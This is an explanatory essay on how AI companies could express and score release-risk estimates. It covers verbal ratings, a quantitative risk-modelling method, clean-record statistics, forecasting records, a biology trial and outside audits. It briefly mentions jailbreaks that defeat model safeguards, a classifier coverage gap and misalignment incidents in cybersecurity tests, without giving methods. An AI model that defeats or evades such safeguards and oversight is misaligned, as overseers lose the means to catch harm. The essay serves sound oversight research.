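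Verbal ratings also make it hard to tell whether a company's risk estimate has changed much. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it rated the risk from misalignment "very low". By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1, it had raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. If "very low" meant 1 in 1,000 and "low" meant 1 in 100, the estimate rose tenfold. But it may hardly have changed if "very low" covers everything up to 1 in 200 and "low" begins just above that.

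The safety figures that companies and researchers publish are usually test results, not estimates of the harm a release would cause. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% relied on pass or fail rates. In one example, a model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Taking into account how often users make such requests, they estimated that the model would give about 1 and 7 harmful replies per 100,000 requests, respectively. Similar test results can therefore correspond to quite different rates of harmful replies in use, and even those rates don't measure how many people come to harm.

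### Building a risk estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, developed by the research organisation SaferAI, for turning test results into estimates of harm. The steps are to choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests that indicate what a model can do, estimate how that ability changes each part, and combine the results.

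The table gives an invented example of a criminal attack.

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (50 groups) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of spreading, once inside | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of forcing a payment, after spreading | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 45 |
| Damage at $1 million each | $20 million | $45 million |

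The model adds $25 million a year in expected damage. But errors in the three probabilities multiply, so if the experts overstate each one by a quarter, the estimated damage is almost twice as high as it should be.

Past incidents help estimate the first column, but the second requires judgment. Murray and colleagues show experts a test task and ask them to suppose it is the hardest the model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal group using that model would get into a network. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty links test scores to probabilities. The experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. For the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity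 experts, and nine took part.

The researchers needed thousands of estimates, so they also had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. In validation tests, the AI's estimates rose with task difficulty and changed sensibly when attackers or defenders were stronger. They closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two similar tests of ability differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These checks show the method is fairly consistent, but none of them compares an estimate with what later happened.

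Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges the experts gave and calculates the damage each time. This produces estimates such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year", which someone could score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably understates the total risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. It also leaves out some connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier.

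Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage would be easy to refute if damage stayed the same. Smaller effects would be hard to see. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 10% increase would add $50 billion, far less than the uncertainty about the current total. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

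### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose every release has the same probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The probability of n releases without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 releases, this is 0.61 if p is 1% and 0.08 if p is 5%. Fifty releases without a disaster therefore favour 1% over 5% by a factor of about eight, but don't rule out 5%.

The largest risk that is still plausible after a clean record is roughly 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p.

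| Releases without a disaster | Upper limit on the risk per release (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A company would need about 300 releases without a disaster to show that the risk is below 1%. If one release caused a disaster, the company would need about 470 in total.

The Brier score doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose one assessor always gives a risk of 1%, another always gives 5%, and 5% is correct. After 50 releases, the first assessor has the better score if there has been at most one disaster, which happens 28% of the time.

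Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every release is equally risky. New models can do more than old ones, and companies change their safeguards. Suppose the first 40 releases each had a risk of 0.1% and the last ten each had a risk of 5%. The chance of 50 clean releases would be 0.58, almost the same as if every release had a 1% risk, but the next release would have a 5% risk. If only the last ten releases resemble the next one, the company has ten relevant cases and can't rule out a risk of 26%.

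Releases can also fail together if several models share a safeguard that someone learns to defeat. Recent releases provide less evidence than older ones because there has been less time for harm to appear. Some models never provide a release outcome because they are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

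*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers in other industries establish one-in-a-billion risks. Rather than counting disasters, they trace the combinations of smaller failures that could lead to one, which can be common enough to measure. This approach is harder to apply to AI because developers don't design a model's internal parts individually and have only a limited understanding of how the model works.

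### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or someone's judgment. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no suitable past cases and no such theory, and that there is no good reason to trust people's judgments about it. Stating those judgments as precise numbers may make them seem more reliable than they are.

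One reply is that a company still has to judge the risk even if it avoids numbers. Koessler and colleagues note that releasing a model means accepting some level of risk, whether or not the company states one. Murray and colleagues add that vague claims are harder to correct. A company that predicts a "significant" rise in damage can describe almost any result as consistent with its prediction.

A rough estimate can be good enough when a decision depends only on which side of a threshold the risk falls, provided all the credible estimates fall on the same side. Estimates of extinction risk often don't. A government with a threshold of 1% would act on the experts' average in the conditional-trees study but not on the superforecasters'.

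Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a probability of extinction can't settle a policy question by itself. Their argument is much weaker against a forecast that someone will defeat a model's safeguards within 90 days, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates in general inform decisions but not determine them, and would give the estimates more influence if they become more reliable.

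### Forecasts of AI progress have been too low

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In 2021, paid forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by the following summer. The best score was 50%, according to *AI Forecasting: One Year In* by Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a larger tournament it ran in 2022. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to what actually happened. The first three rows concern the best scores reached by mid-2025.

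| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast 0.84, both close to the worst possible. The four outcomes reflect the same rapid progress, so the forecasting failures are not independent. But they are a warning to any company that chooses safeguards based on the abilities it expects its models to have in a year.

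Forecasts of practical effects can be wrong in the other direction. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR in early 2025, experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved a lot since, but the error shows why a company should forecast test scores and real-world effects separately.

### What a company could forecast on the release date

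A company can't wait for 300 releases, but it can record forecasts of more common events on the day it decides.

| Forecast fixed at release | How to resolve it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score in an outside organisation's test | Published result | Weeks |
| Someone finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards) that works on many kinds of dangerous request | Reports from paid testers and the public | 90 days |
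| A safeguard stops working for more than a day | Independent check of the company's logs | 90 days, then again after a year |
| An incident above a stated level of harm involves the model | Outside investigation | 90 days |
| A trial finds that the model helps novices with dangerous tasks | Published result | A year or more |

Suppose a company makes ten releases a year and answers 20 such questions each time. The 200 outcomes aren't independent, because an unexpectedly capable model could affect many of them at once. If scores on questions about the same release have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 questions provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the year's 200 provide about as much as 42. That is enough to detect large errors. For example, if the company gave a group of these events a 20% chance and 45% of them happened, luck would be unlikely to explain the difference.

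The company should also record the probability of a serious jailbreak above which it would have delayed the release. An evaluator could then calculate the single-threshold charge as well as the Brier score.

Some failures take longer than 90 days to come to light. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had missed the gap, and finding it led the company to retroactively revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk. A question about safeguard failures would have resolved "no" after 90 days, and the company would have got a good score for a wrong forecast. Someone therefore needs to check the answers again later, because otherwise a company could improve its record by looking less carefully for problems.

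The record should identify the exact model and safeguards, the probabilities, the time of the decision, and the evidence available by then. Existing Risk Reports don't quite match this. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months rather than with each release, though it also publishes separate analyses of much more capable models. The August report covered events up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on that report, says that Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report. If later evidence justifies a new forecast, the original should stay on the record.

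Separate forecasts for a full release, a limited release and a delay would be more useful for the decision, but only the chosen option would have an outcome to score against. Internal test results would still be available if the company cancelled the release.

Good scores on these questions wouldn't prove that a company can estimate the risk of catastrophe. In the invented cyberattack, a company might be well calibrated about the chance that the attack gets into a network and still be wrong about how much damage follows. But if a company repeatedly underestimated jailbreaks, outsiders would have good reason to doubt a "very low" rating that relied on its safeguards.

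### A biology judgment and a later trial

A randomised trial published in February 2026 shows that matching a release judgment with an outcome can be difficult. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Anthropic published its first Risk Report the same month as the trial.

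| | Anthropic's rating | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Models from mid-2025 |
| People | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | 153 novices |
| What it measures | Risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical or biological weapon, after safeguards | Completion of core laboratory tasks |
| Result | "Very low but not negligible" | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

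The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished the tasks that it couldn't rule out an important one. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, and a rise of 6 would nearly double the rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, so it belongs to the generation of models that the trial tested. Anthropic had given it lighter protections than it gave its more capable models, and the result fits that choice, though only weakly. Opus 4.6 is newer and more capable, so the trial shows little about it. The trial didn't find an effect on laboratory work, but it didn't measure the chance of a catastrophe, so it doesn't confirm the "very low" rating for either model.

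The decision to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 would be a better match. Anthropic added stronger protections to that model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. It could also have recorded a probability that a trial of this kind would find a significant benefit to novices. A forecast of 0.40 would have scored 0.16, and a forecast of 0.10 would have scored 0.01. The score would have tested Anthropic's understanding of how much the models helped, but not whether the protections' benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

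In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its latest models had reached the threshold for helping with known types of weapon but not the one for new types. A trial of 2025 models can't show whether that judgment was right. A trial could score a release decision only if someone planned it around the model in question and registered the forecasts before it began.

### Would outside audits provide the record?

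In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor can check that a company has controls and follows them without seeing a probability. The audits could therefore help create a record of forecasts only if their terms require one.

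The auditors' independence matters too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a loophole in the accord's independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to publish an embarrassing score.

Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its procedures, but that review won't assess outcomes. Its policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so for the August report.

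External reviews can be valuable without scoring anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Readers can learn from this that the argument was weak, but they would need a forecast record to see how often the company's arguments led to wrong predictions.

Some proposals would produce actual probabilities. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are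 illustrative judgments.

A release could depend on an assessor's estimate of catastrophic risk, which nobody could check against outcomes for many years. Governments could also ask competing assessors to forecast the same jailbreaks, safeguard failures and test results. An auditor could keep the forecasts sealed from the release date, examine the company's logs after 90 days and again after a year, and then publish the scores.
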